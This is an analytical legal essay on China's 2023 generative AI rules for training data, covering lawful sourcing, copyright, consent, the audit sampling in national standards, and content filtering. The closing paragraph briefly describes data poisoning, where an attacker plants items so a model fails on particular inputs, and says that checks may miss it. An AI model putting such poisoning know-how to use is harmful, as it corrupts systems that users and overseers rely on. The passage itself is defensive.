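# Training data rules in China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

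## What the Interim Measures require of training data

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have governed chatbots, image generators and similar public services since 15 August 2023. They were the country's first rules specifically for such services. Article 7 covers training data (the text, images, audio and video from which a model learns). Companies must get this data from lawful sources, avoid infringing intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground to use personal information. They must also work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

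The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the national internet regulator, led the drafting and released a first draft for comment on 11 April 2023. It adopted the final version on 23 May, according to the official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (国家网信办, 2023). Six other authorities agreed to it: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. The joint order is dated 10 July and was published on 13 July.

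### Who has to comply

Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to offer content-generating services to the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines a "provider" as any organisation or individual that offers such a service, including a company that offers its model through a programming interface for other companies' software to use. A provider need not have trained a model itself. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023), Duan, Cai and Jin of the law firm Han Kun conclude that a Chinese company must also comply if it builds a foreign model into its own public product.

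Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures therefore do not cover a university lab that trains a model for a paper, or a bank whose staff use an in-house chatbot to draft memos. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal information, still apply to both.

The exemption in Article 2 is hard to reconcile with Article 7, because a company normally trains a model before launching it. Suppose a company pre-trains a model from January to May (pre-training is the first, large-scale training, which gives a model general knowledge). In June it fine-tunes the model, training it further to adapt it, which the Measures call "optimization training". It opens the service to the public in September. Article 2 seems to exempt all the work the company did on the data before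 then, because it was not yet offering the public anything. Yet Article 7 sets rules for how providers must carry out pre-training.

It seems more sensible to read Article 7 as making a company that launches a service answerable for the training data it has already used. If the article covered only training done after launch, it would not apply to the first model of any new service. An established provider would then have to follow it when training its next model, while a newcomer doing the same work would not. Other wording in the Measures supports the broader reading. Article 8 places duties on providers for data labelling during research and development, and Article 19 lets inspectors ask a provider where its training data came from, which concerns training already done.

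The Measures do not state this rule outright, though. The official questions and answers for journalists, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, give the exemption in one answer and the training data duties in another, and do not connect them. Duan and colleagues think the exemption "greatly reduces the compliance burden at the model development stage". That is right for a model that will never be offered to the public, but it seems to overstate the benefit for a company that plans to launch. The checks in the national standards begin before a company collects any data, and a company that kept no records during research will have none to show at launch.

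### The five clauses of Article 7

1. **Sources.** Providers must use data and foundation models that have lawful sources. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build, so a provider that trained nothing still has to care where its model came from. The Measures do not define "lawful sources".
2. **Intellectual property.** Where intellectual property is involved, providers must not infringe rights that others lawfully hold. The clause creates no exception for training and no new right against it. Whether copying a novel into a training set infringes is a question for copyright law.
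3. **Personal information.** Providers must obtain the person's consent or meet one of the other conditions in laws and administrative regulations.
4. **Quality.** Providers must take effective measures to raise the quality of training data and to strengthen its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.
5. **Everything else.** Providers must follow the other relevant provisions of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and similar legislation, along with the requirements of the competent regulators. That last item is open-ended: regulators can add demands without amending the Measures.

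The first three clauses set conditions that a provider either meets or fails. Clause 4 requires effort, so errors remaining in the data do not by themselves put a provider in breach of it.

### The articles that give it effect

Article 4 mostly concerns what a service produces. Services must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, harms national security or the country's image, promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or false and harmful. The only paragraph that mentions training data requires effective measures against discrimination at every stage, including the selection of that data. The grounds in the Chinese text are ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also lists race, but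 the final Chinese text dropped that word from the April draft and added health.

National standards extend the ban on harmful output to training data. The most important, GB/T 45654, is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It requires providers to screen training data for "illegal and unhealthy information", a term that covers 29 listed risks. The list follows Article 4 almost paragraph by paragraph, so the content barred from training data is broadly the same as the content models may not produce. Eight risks concern politically or otherwise prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.

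Article 8 covers data labelling, which means attaching tags, categories or judgements to examples so that a model can learn from them. Providers must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labelling, check samples for accuracy, and train and supervise labellers. The labelling provision in the April draft applied only to manual labelling. The final Chinese text has no such limit, although AGORA's English version still has "manual tagging". The difference matters because software now does some of the labelling. GB/T 45654 defines labelling as manual or automatic.

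Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not define the phrase. According to the CAC (国家网信办) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. The notice still names the "interim" Measures as its basis.

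Article 19 requires providers to explain to inspectors, on request, the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Providers must also supply the technical and data support that the inspectors need. The inspectors must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. The article does not give the public a right to the same explanation.

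Most of the penalties in Article 21 come from other legislation, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Where those laws contain no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. The consequences of a breach therefore depend on the clause. Misuse of personal information falls under a statute with its own sanctions, but a failure to improve the diversity of a dataset may well carry no penalty under any other law, in which case suspension is the heaviest measure available short of police or criminal proceedings.

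### What changed between the draft and the final text

The April draft was stricter on most of these points. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) provides the draft's wording in Chinese and English.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Providers bear responsibility for the legality of data sources | Providers must use data and foundation models with lawful sources |
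| Intellectual property | Data must not contain infringing content | Providers must not infringe rights that others lawfully hold |
| Personal information | Consent or another legal ground | The same in substance |
| Quality | Providers must be able to guarantee truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve them |
| Further requirements | Those of the CAC | Those of all the competent authorities |
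| Explaining the data | Source, scale, type and quality, as information that could affect users' trust or choices | Source, scale and type, among other things, to inspectors |
| Fine specific to the Measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The quality requirement changed the most. No company could honestly give the draft's guarantee of truthfulness for data drawn from much of the web, and a single false statement in the training set would arguably have been a breach. Duan and colleagues attribute the softer wording to industry comments and the technical limits of the time. The drafters also softened the rule on output. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final Article 4 asks providers to take effective measures to improve its accuracy and reliability. The new wording on training data also makes a breach harder to prove. A regulator who finds false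 material in a dataset presumably has to show that the provider's measures were inadequate, and the Measures contain no test of adequacy.

The draft prohibited training data containing content that infringed intellectual property, so one pirated book among millions of files would have put the provider in breach, whatever the provider had done to keep it out. The final clause applies to the provider's own conduct and refers to rights that exist under other laws. This loosens the requirement, though how much depends on how courts treat copying for training.

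Clause 1 of the final article still requires data with lawful sources, and it extends the requirement to foundation models, which the draft's Article 7 did not mention. The drafters did remove the opening sentence of the draft article, which made providers responsible for the legality of the sources of their pre-training and fine-tuning data. Library of Congress' *China*, a prominent legal note of July 2023, reports that this language "has been removed" and that a duty to improve data quality stands there "instead". This is misleading because the requirement for lawful sources remains, and the draft already had a stronger version of the quality duty.

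Other evidence also indicates that the lawful-source requirement survived. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023) compares the two texts and marks each article as adjusted, added to or deleted from. It labels Article 7 "adjusted" and marks no deletion there, although it does mark deletions in other articles. The official answers to journalists also list lawful sources first among the training data duties. The character of the requirement may have changed, however. "Bear responsibility for" reads like a guarantee that every source is lawful, while "use data with lawful sources" is a rule of conduct, which perhaps leaves more room for a provider that checked carefully and was deceived.

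The scope also narrowed, but how much depends on how one reads the draft. In the English translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft covers the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only development or use for the purpose of serving the public. Article 2 of the final Measures removed this ambiguity for research that stays private by exempting it.

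### The standards and what "recommended" means

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, supplies the detail that the Measures lack. It released a draft of basic security requirements in October 2023 and finished the document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* presents TC260-003 as groundwork for a later national standard and notes one addition to the October draft, a requirement that providers assess the security of their hardware and software supply chains. A draft of the national standard was ready by May 2024.

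The finished standard, GB/T 45654, appeared on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Two companion standards have the same dates. GB/T 45674 covers data annotation (labelling), and GB/T 45652, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers pre-training and fine-tuning data. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会) issued GB/T 45652, which sets separate requirements for collecting, preparing and using each kind of data. Providers can assess themselves against it or have an outside body do so. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654 include companies subject to the rules, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

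The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. Article 25 forbids anyone to provide a service that falls short of a mandatory standard, but the law has no such ban for recommended standards. TC260-003, which TC260 published as *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), had even lower status. Its title page labels it a "technical document", which is not a type of standard that the law recognises.

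These standards use "shall" throughout. In a recommended standard, the word marks what a company must do to conform, but it creates no legal duty to conform. For example, the general security part of GB/T 45652 has 15 expected results. A company must achieve 11 of them for the assessor to judge it compliant. The other four are optional, and one of them is filtering out data that an attacker has planted to corrupt the model.

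A recommended standard can still bind a company in two ways. First, the Standardization Law requires companies to announce which standards they implement (Article 27) and makes them liable under civil law if their services fall short of a standard they have announced (Article 36). Second, regulators may expect companies to follow the standard. The introduction to GB/T 45654 lists support for filing, testing and evaluation among the standard's purposes, and clause 5 of Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to meet regulators' requirements. Ignoring the standard is not in itself illegal, but a provider that does so may find it hard to show officials that its data is lawful and its measures effective. How far officials insist on the stricter parts is less certain, and CSET calls their enforceability unclear, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed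 at which they release new models.

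## Lawful sources, copyright and personal information

The first three clauses of Article 7 require three separate permissions, often from three different people. If a blog contains a wedding photograph, the blog's owner decides whether crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) may collect it. The photographer usually holds the copyright and so controls copying, and the couple have rights over the personal information in it. A company with only the blogger's approval can pass a check on sources and still breach the clauses on copyright and personal information.

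### Proving where data came from

Providers depend on the standards for a working definition of "lawful sources". GB/T 45654 divides training data into four kinds and requires different proof for each. An assessor checks a random sample, and everything in the sample has to pass.

| Kind of data | What the provider needs | What the assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the dataset's licence, or authorisation documents | At least 10% of the datasets |
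| Self-collected data, including web crawls | Collection records, and nothing that others have expressly put off limits | At least 1,000 items for the records, and 100 for forbidden material |
| Commercial data | A valid contract, the supplier's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety, and a review of these | At least 10% of the transaction records |
| User input | Records of the user's authorisation | At least 10% of the inputs, or 1,000 items |

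Forbidden material includes pages that a website closes to crawlers through robots.txt, a file listing what they should not access, and personal information that someone has refused to let others collect. The sample of 100 is small, so if 1% of a crawl came from closed pages, the assessor would miss all of it about 37% of the time.

Some open-source datasets contain only links. Under the standard, whatever a provider downloads through those links counts as self-collected, so an open licence on a list of image addresses does not cover the images. The provider needs its own collection records and must respect each site's restrictions.

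Providers must also give users a convenient way to stop their input being used for training, and tell them about it prominently. The standard's example is a setting within four clicks of the main screen. An opt-out alone would not produce the authorisation records that the standard also requires, so a provider presumably gets authorisation through its user agreement as well. Neither the agreement nor the setting provides consent from other people whose data a user enters, such as a colleague whose medical report the user pastes in.

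GB/T 45652 adds source metadata, meaning information about origin that stays attached to each sample. For web data, this is the address of the sample or its page; for an outside dataset, the name of the dataset and the organisation behind it; and for user input, the name of the service and an identifier for the user. The assessor checks at least 1,000 samples for each type of source. With this metadata, a company that receives a complaint about a website can find everything it took from that site.

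### Pirated books and another model's outputs

Suppose a provider downloads an openly licensed dataset that turns out to contain pirated novels. The licence doesn't cover the novels, because the dataset's compiler had no rights in them to license. The provider still passes GB/T 45654's source check, because it complied with the licence.

The standard separately forbids infringing intellectual property, but its audit for this does not sample the training data. The assessor reads the provider's policies and technical documents, interviews the person in charge, tries test prompts, and looks at the complaints channel and the user agreement. Infringing novels in the data could easily go unnoticed. GB/T 45652 has a better test. The assessor draws at least 1,000 processed samples and checks how the provider identified and handled the main infringement risks. Even so, if the novels made up 0.1% of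 the items, a sample of 1,000 would miss them about 37% of the time. A provider that finds infringing material before training must not use it.

Datasets, like publications, can be distributed without their creator's permission. *“说法”特别策划* (人民网, 2026) describes a company that spent almost three years building a collection of voice recordings, then found part of it on another company's website, where registered users could download it. A developer who took the recordings from that site might have a licence from a company that had no right to grant it.

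When a provider collects AI-generated data for fine-tuning, GB/T 45652 requires it to record which company's service produced the data, the version, the time and a data identifier. The pre-training part of the standard has no matching rule. Data from an outside organisation also needs a contract, licence or other authorisation, which a record of its origin does not provide. If the other company's terms prohibit training on its outputs, the provider's own records could become evidence against it.

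The other company may have a better claim for breach of contract or unfair competition than for copyright infringement. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two Chinese decisions that recognised copyright in AI-generated images because the users' prompts and revisions showed enough personal expression. On that reasoning, the rights belong to the user, and output with little human input may have no copyright. On unfair competition, 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, warn that large-scale scraping of a public platform can qualify if it substitutes for the platform's service or free-rides on its data. A model developer could try a similar argument about its model's outputs.

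### Whether training infringes copyright

Chinese law has no express exception for training. The Copyright Law lists the circumstances in which people may use a work without permission or payment, and Ran and colleagues note that training a commercial model is not expressly among them. The list ends with other circumstances provided by laws and administrative regulations, but lawyers dispute whether any law or regulation now in force covers training. Chinese law also has no exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections of works), and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) says this makes training on copyrighted works legally riskier. *人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制* (马 and 汪, 2025) finds the fair-use clause poorly adapted to AI and argues for a more systematic fair-use regime.

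Some scholars think courts could permit training without a new copyright exception. One theory is "non-expressive use". Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, and training breaks a novel into fragments that serve as statistical samples of language. On this view, the developer does not use the novel for its expression, so copyright does not apply.

The theory has trouble accounting for the copying that happens before the statistical analysis. A developer normally downloads and stores the whole novel, including its expression. 叶 and colleagues think that loading, analysing and storing works on a server is very likely to infringe the reproduction right. The theory also fits some models badly. Someone who trains an image model on pictures of a single cartoon character so that it can draw that character is using the pictures for their expression.

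According to Ran and colleagues, the reproduction right covers stable, tangible copies, and permanently storing works in a training dataset is likely to count as reproduction on its face. Some scholars argue that a developer could avoid this through "temporary reproduction", which means loading works only into temporary memory that clears when training ends.

GB/T 45652 requires providers to back up stored training data, filter all of it before use and let assessors draw samples from it. A company would struggle to meet these requirements if its copies of works disappeared when the computer shut down.

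Supporters of fair use can also point to a remark in a Hangzhou case about Ultraman, the Japanese superhero. The defendant ran a platform where users uploaded Ultraman pictures and used them to train LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a character or style. The court held the platform liable for contributory infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. But the court refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman material, partly because users might "study, research, appreciate, or otherwise make fair use of" images they had stored.

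Some practitioners read the court's remark as covering training. Ran and colleagues disagree, because the court was discussing users' stored images and nobody had presented evidence that the company trained its own base model on Ultraman. Their reading seems right insofar as the remark explains only why a deletion order would go too far. The remark is a weak basis for letting a company copy millions of works to build a commercial product. A Shanghai ruling on models trained on an animation character, upheld on appeal in 2026, also concerns something much narrower than general pre-training. In any event, Chinese judgments do not bind later courts.

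### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

The Supreme People's Court left open how to treat training on works without permission when it released *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), 24 articles on how courts should handle AI disputes, on 7 September 2026. Li Jian, the head of the court's Third Civil Division, said that views on the question differed widely during drafting, as 孟 (2026) reports in *最高法发布重要《意见》*. The drafters plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers to judges' questions until they have more experience, according to 姜 (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*. Earlier commentary on copyright is therefore still largely current.

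The opinions do address training in four other ways:

- **Voices.** Under Article 4, a person can sue someone who uses their voice as training material without consent and generates a recognisable imitation, unless the law provides otherwise.
- **Public personal information.** Under Article 6, training on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe the person's rights if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. Uses with a major effect on the person's rights need consent as the law provides.
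- **Evidence.** Under Article 12, a developer that denies copyright infringement must produce evidence about its training data sources, the training process and how the model operates.
- **Rights in data.** Courts should protect the rights of developers who lawfully obtained data by collecting, deriving, buying or licensing it. Copyright protects datasets that qualify as works.

In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, Zhao describes the opinions as a judicial policy document. They create no new law but have considerable practical authority over how courts apply existing law.

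The evidence rule may matter most to copyright owners. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that China has no mature, uniform system for disclosing complete training datasets in litigation. Under the rule, a novelist who shows that a chatbot produced text substantially similar to a novel can now pressure the developer to explain its data. The rule helps much less when a novel was used in training but never shows up in the output, because it depends on similar output.

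It also gives companies a reason to keep the source records described above, whatever the standards' legal status. Good records can support a defence, though they can also show that the company downloaded its books from a pirate site.

### Consent and public information

Consent is the usual basis for training on personal information, and sensitive information, such as biometric data, requires separate consent. The Personal Information Protection Law also allows some processing without consent, for example to perform a contract with the person, meet a legal duty or respond to an emergency. These grounds rarely help a company that trains on pages about millions of strangers, for which the ground covering information already public is much more useful.

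Personal information can be used with consent or on another legal ground. CSET's English translation of GB/T 45654 obscures this by requiring consent "and" compliance with other legal circumstances, although the audit instructions in the same translation use "or", as does the Chinese text of GB/T 45652. CSET's introduction also overstates the rule when it describes keeping out personal information and copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission. For copyrighted works, the rule is that developers must not infringe copyright.

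The lawyer 游 (2026) points out in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* that Article 6 of the opinions mostly restates the existing rule on public information and applies it to training. Courts judge "reasonable scope" by the purpose of the processing, the sensitivity of the information, the possible effect on the person, and the uses the person could have expected when the information became public. Reasonable scope is much harder to judge for a post about depression in a public support forum than for a professor's university profile. The right to refuse may also be of little use to people who do not know which companies have their data.

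The main unsettled question is how the law treats faces and voices. On a strict reading they are biometric data, so a company needs separate consent even for a public photograph. On a more permissive reading, an ordinary photograph becomes sensitive only when someone uses it to identify a person or in a way that harms their dignity. 游 thinks the court favours the permissive reading but could not say so openly because of the statute. But a model trained on public photographs may learn to match faces with names, and blocking answers that identify people does not remove that ability.

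### The 4,000-item audit

Under GB/T 45654, an assessor uses random samples to test compliance with the personal information rules. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items from the whole training set and checks them for personal information. Any item that contains it must be covered by consent or another legal ground. The assessor does the same for sensitive personal information, with separate consent in place of ordinary consent. A single failure in either sample means the training data fails the audit.

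If a share *p* of the items lacks a legal ground, the chance that a sample of 4,000 passes is (1 − *p*)^4000, assuming the assessor spots every problem.

| Share of items without a legal ground | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 2% |
| 0.01% | About 67% |
| 0.001% | About 96% |

The personal information requirements are hard to meet with web data. Bylines, comments and staff lists are common, so personal information probably appears on far more than one page in a thousand. A provider that crawls the web cannot realistically get consent from everyone, so it has to rely on the public-information rule for almost all the personal information it does not filter out. That rule does not cover a leaked home address, and a crawler may be unable to tell a leaked address from one that its owner published.

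Passing also does not show that every item in a dataset has a legal ground. A dataset of 10 billion items, 0.01% of which lack one, would contain a million such items and still pass about two times in three.

The result also depends on what counts as an item, which the standard's definitions do not specify. Suppose each web page has 20 sentences, and one page in a thousand fails because of a single sentence. The same dataset would have a 2% chance of passing if each page counts as an item, but an 82% chance if each sentence does.

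GB/T 45652 causes a further problem for providers that rely on public information. Its data collection requirements accept consent or another legal ground, but its audit checks only for records of the person's authorisation. For fine-tuning data, the requirements themselves specify authorisation for any personal information left after filtering. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 6 of the opinions and GB/T 45654 but still fail GB/T 45652 as written. Assessors may accept other legal grounds in practice, but removing personal information from the fine-tuning data is safer. Removal is also easier there because fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller.

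## Truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity

Clause 4 of Article 7 covers the content of training data, regardless of who owns it. It names four qualities: truthfulness (真实性), accuracy (准确性), objectivity (客观性) and diversity (多样性). Neither the Measures nor the standards define these words. In ordinary use, truthful data describes things that exist or happened, accurate data is correct in its details, objective data is not slanted, and diverse data comes from many places and covers many subjects.

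The first Chinese term can also mean authenticity, which is how CSET translates it in GB/T 45654. Data can be authentic without being truthful, as with a genuine recording of a fraudster's sales pitch in which most of the claims are false.

Of the four qualities, the standards set numerical requirements only for diversity, and these are easy to meet. Their most precise tests are for illegal and unhealthy information, which clause 4 does not mention.

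### Three duties without a threshold

GB/T 45652 requires providers to assess the truthfulness of their pre-training and fine-tuning data. It does not specify a method, a maximum share of false statements or what to do afterwards. The assessor checks design documents, logs and equipment to see whether the provider carried out an assessment, so a provider would pass this item even if it found a third of its data to be false and trained on it anyway.

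Fine-tuning data gets closer attention. Providers must check it for factual errors and, in specialised fields, find and deal with wrong, misleading, invented or doctored content. If they train on AI-generated text, they must assess the risk of hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a model). The assessor mostly checks that the provider has recorded findings on these points, not whether the findings are correct. A general system for rating the quality of fine-tuning data is optional.

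Accuracy has clearer consequences, though only in labelling. Under GB/T 45674, the facts in a labelled answer must be correct, including those about geography, history and science. Someone must check a sample of each batch by hand. Labellers redo inaccurate work, but if the sample contains illegal and unhealthy information, the whole batch is discarded. The standard sets no sample size or acceptable error rate for this check. It is more exact about safety labelling, which is used to train a model to respond safely to risky requests. A reviewer must approve every safety-labelled item, and a batch is void if more than 5% of its items fail the safety check.

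The standards give the least support to the objectivity requirement. Labelling rules must guide labellers towards objective data, and the assessor for GB/T 45654 checks that the rules contain specific instructions on this. There is no separate objectivity check for pre-training data. The standards also do not explain what makes an answer objective. In GB/T 45674, a sample answer to a tourist's question about Beijing reads like promotional material, praising the city's history and modern vitality and recommending it to travellers from all over the world.

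### Diversity as a count of sources

GB/T 45652 requires each type of data to come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of that type. Text in each language is a separate type, as are code, images, audio and video. A provider could therefore take 99% of its English text from one website and 1% from another.

Read literally, the 1% rule also limits diversity, because if every source must supply at least 1% of a type of data, that type can have no more than 100 sources. GB/T 45654 gives a single domain name as an example of a source, and a large web crawl covers far more than 100 domains. The audit instructions in GB/T 45652 apply the 1% to each "kind" of source, which may let an assessor treat all websites together. That reading makes more sense, but the wording of the requirement does not clearly support it.

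Both standards also require a "reasonable" share of domestic data when a provider uses foreign data, but neither defines "reasonable". A corpus (a body of training data) with no foreign data automatically meets this requirement. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

None of this measures the range of opinions, regions or dialects in the data. For example, two newspapers count as two sources even if they print the same agency reports.

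### The 29 risks, and the other two

The tests for illegal and unhealthy information depend on a list in an appendix to GB/T 45654.

| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion; endangering national security and interests or harming the country's image; separatism or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence or pornography; false and harmful information; other content banned by law |
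| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other commercial wrongs |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; harm to reputation; harm to honour; breach of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |

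Each group ends with a catch-all, so the list is less closed than the number 29 suggests.

Two more risks apply to content that a model generates, bringing the total for such content to 31. They concern services that need particular care, such as medical information, psychological counselling and automatic control. The first is content that seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream views, and the second is content that has no serious errors but does not help the user.

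The tests that check training data for illegal and unhealthy information do not cover these two. So a false statement counts against a corpus only if it is also harmful or falls under another heading, such as damage to someone's reputation.

### One corpus from start to finish

Suppose a provider wants to build a text corpus in Chinese and English from four sources. The last column shows the true share of items in each source with illegal and unhealthy information. The provider does not know this share.

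| Source | Items | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese science website | 4 million | 1% |
| Chinese newspaper collection | 3 million | 2% |
| Open-source set of English web pages | 3 million | 4.5% |
| Chinese discussion forum | 2 million | 8% |

The provider must test a random sample from each source before collecting from it and again after collection, and must reject any source in which the share exceeds 5%. The forum should fail, but its chance of passing depends on the sample size, which GB/T 45654 does not set. With samples of 100 items, the forum would pass one test about 18% of the time and both about 3% of the time. With samples of 1,000, it would almost never pass even one.

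Without the forum, Chinese text still has two sources, but English has only one. The provider needs a little over 30,000 items from a second English source to reach 1%, which is too few to affect the figures below.

About 235,000 of the remaining 10 million items contain illegal and unhealthy information. The provider must filter the whole corpus, using methods such as keywords, classification models (software that sorts items into categories) and manual checks. If the filter catches 60% of the bad items, about 94,000 remain, or just under 1% of the corpus.

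An assessor checks at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. A sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 failures and still pass. This corpus would have about 38 on average, so it would pass almost every time. It would have passed just as easily before filtering, when the share of failures was 2.35%.

The chance of passing falls steeply around the 4% limit, if the assessor judges every item correctly:

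| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 4,000 items |
|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | About 96% |
| 4% | About 52% |
| 4.5% | About 7% |
| 5% | About 0.2% |

A corpus of 10 million items with a 3% failure rate would contain 300,000 bad items and still be nearly certain to pass.

Keyword searches or classification models then test at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. For this corpus that means almost a million items, so the result depends far more on the tool's quality than on chance. If the provider filters the corpus and tests it with the same classifier, the test will find almost nothing, because the filter has already removed whatever the classifier can detect. The 94,000 bad items that remain are the ones it misses. Neither standard requires the provider to use a different tool for the test.

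GB/T 45652 repeats the 96% and 98% checks but adds a much stricter one. The assessor draws at least 1,000 items after preprocessing. Each must be free of illegal and unhealthy information, or the provider must have logged the problem and kept the item out of training. This corpus would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing. For a 50% chance, a provider would need to reduce the share of unlogged bad items to about one in 1,440.

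It is unclear why one standard needs both checks, since any corpus likely to pass the stricter 1,000-item check would easily pass the 96% check. Assessors may treat the 1,000-item check mainly as a test of record-keeping. GB/T 45654, written partly to support filing, does not include the 1,000-item check, so the 96% threshold probably matters more for companies that want to launch a service.

### Where truth and permitted content part

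The list of risks has no exception for true statements. It does not mention the 1989 crackdown on protesters around Tiananmen Square, a subject that Chinese censors suppress, but a cautious provider would probably treat an accurate eyewitness report of the crackdown as harming the country's image or as other content banned by law.

The provider has an incentive to delete the report, because keeping it could add a failure to the count under the standards' checks, while deleting it would carry no penalty. The corpus becomes a worse record of events without the report, though, which might seem a reason to keep it under Clause 4.

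The provider can't avoid Chinese history altogether, though. GB/T 45654 tests models on questions they should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and allows them to refuse no more than 5%. If the filter has removed most independent accounts of a sensitive event, the model will learn its answers mainly from official ones.

The rules are more lenient about false but harmless claims. Suppose a web page repeats the myth that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon. Because the claim is harmless, the page passes the filter and both of the large checks. The provider's truthfulness assessment might catch the claim, but the provider doesn't have to remove it from pre-training data. If the same claim appeared in a labelled answer, a labeller would have to correct it as inaccurate.

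GB/T 45674 has a similar example, a sample answer that explains how to build a perpetual-motion machine. The standard classifies it as seriously contrary to scientific common sense, one of the two risks outside the 29, even though the question has nothing to do with medicine, finance or any other specialised service. The drafters may therefore intend that risk to apply more widely than its heading suggests, at least in labelling.

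Historical writing causes a different problem. A nineteenth-century travel book may be a valuable source while describing an ethnic group as savages. The appendix covers "discriminatory content" and makes no exception for age, quotation or scholarly purpose. A crude keyword filter would also remove a modern essay that quotes the book to criticise it. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, in the English text that AGORA hosts, requires providers to take effective measures to prevent discrimination when selecting training data. A provider could argue that it met this duty by keeping the book and training the model to recognise the prejudice in it. Under the standard, an assessor could still count the passage as a failure, although the 4% allowance would permit some passages like it.

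Elsewhere, the standards allow a model to learn from bad examples. In safety labelling, GB/T 45674 bars risky content from the answers a model should imitate, but not from the prompts or from the bad answers it should learn to avoid. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that providers must filter illegal and unhealthy information out of all training data. The drafters presumably meant to exempt deliberate counterexamples, but did not say so.

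The rules on training with foreign news archives have changed since 2024. TC260-003 prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. This would have ruled out a blocked newspaper's entire archive, including its football results. The source rules in GB/T 45654 no longer contain that clause, so such an archive now appears to face the same tests as any other source, plus the requirement to mix in domestic data. Other laws determine whether a company can lawfully obtain the archive.

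Under the 5% test, whether a provider can use an article depends on what else the publication prints. If 3% of a general newspaper's articles fall under the listed risks, the provider can collect the archive and filter those articles out. A specialist publication on Chinese human rights would almost certainly exceed 5%, and the provider would have to reject all of it, including any articles that fell under none of the listed risks.

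### Safety or censorship

The official case starts with the premise in the introduction to GB/T 45652 that training data directly determines the quality and safety of what a model generates. This has some force because users can sometimes get around a filter on a model's answers, and anyone who runs a copy of the model can switch the filter off. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent is safer in both situations. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to the risk that people might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

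Yet the list of 29 risks does not mention malware or weapons. A technical paper on a toxic compound does not obviously promote violence or terrorism, so a filter based on the list could well leave it in the training data.

The argument about discrimination fits the list better. A model that learns from job advertisements asking for young men may repeat that preference when it helps someone write a new advertisement. Removing such advertisements from the training data addresses the problem early.

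Data poisoning is also a danger. GB/T 45652 describes two forms of it. An attacker may add large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data to make a model worse overall, or plant items with particular features so that the model goes wrong on particular inputs. But the standard only recommends looking for poisoned data, and the checks for illegal content may miss it because a poisoned item can look harmless.

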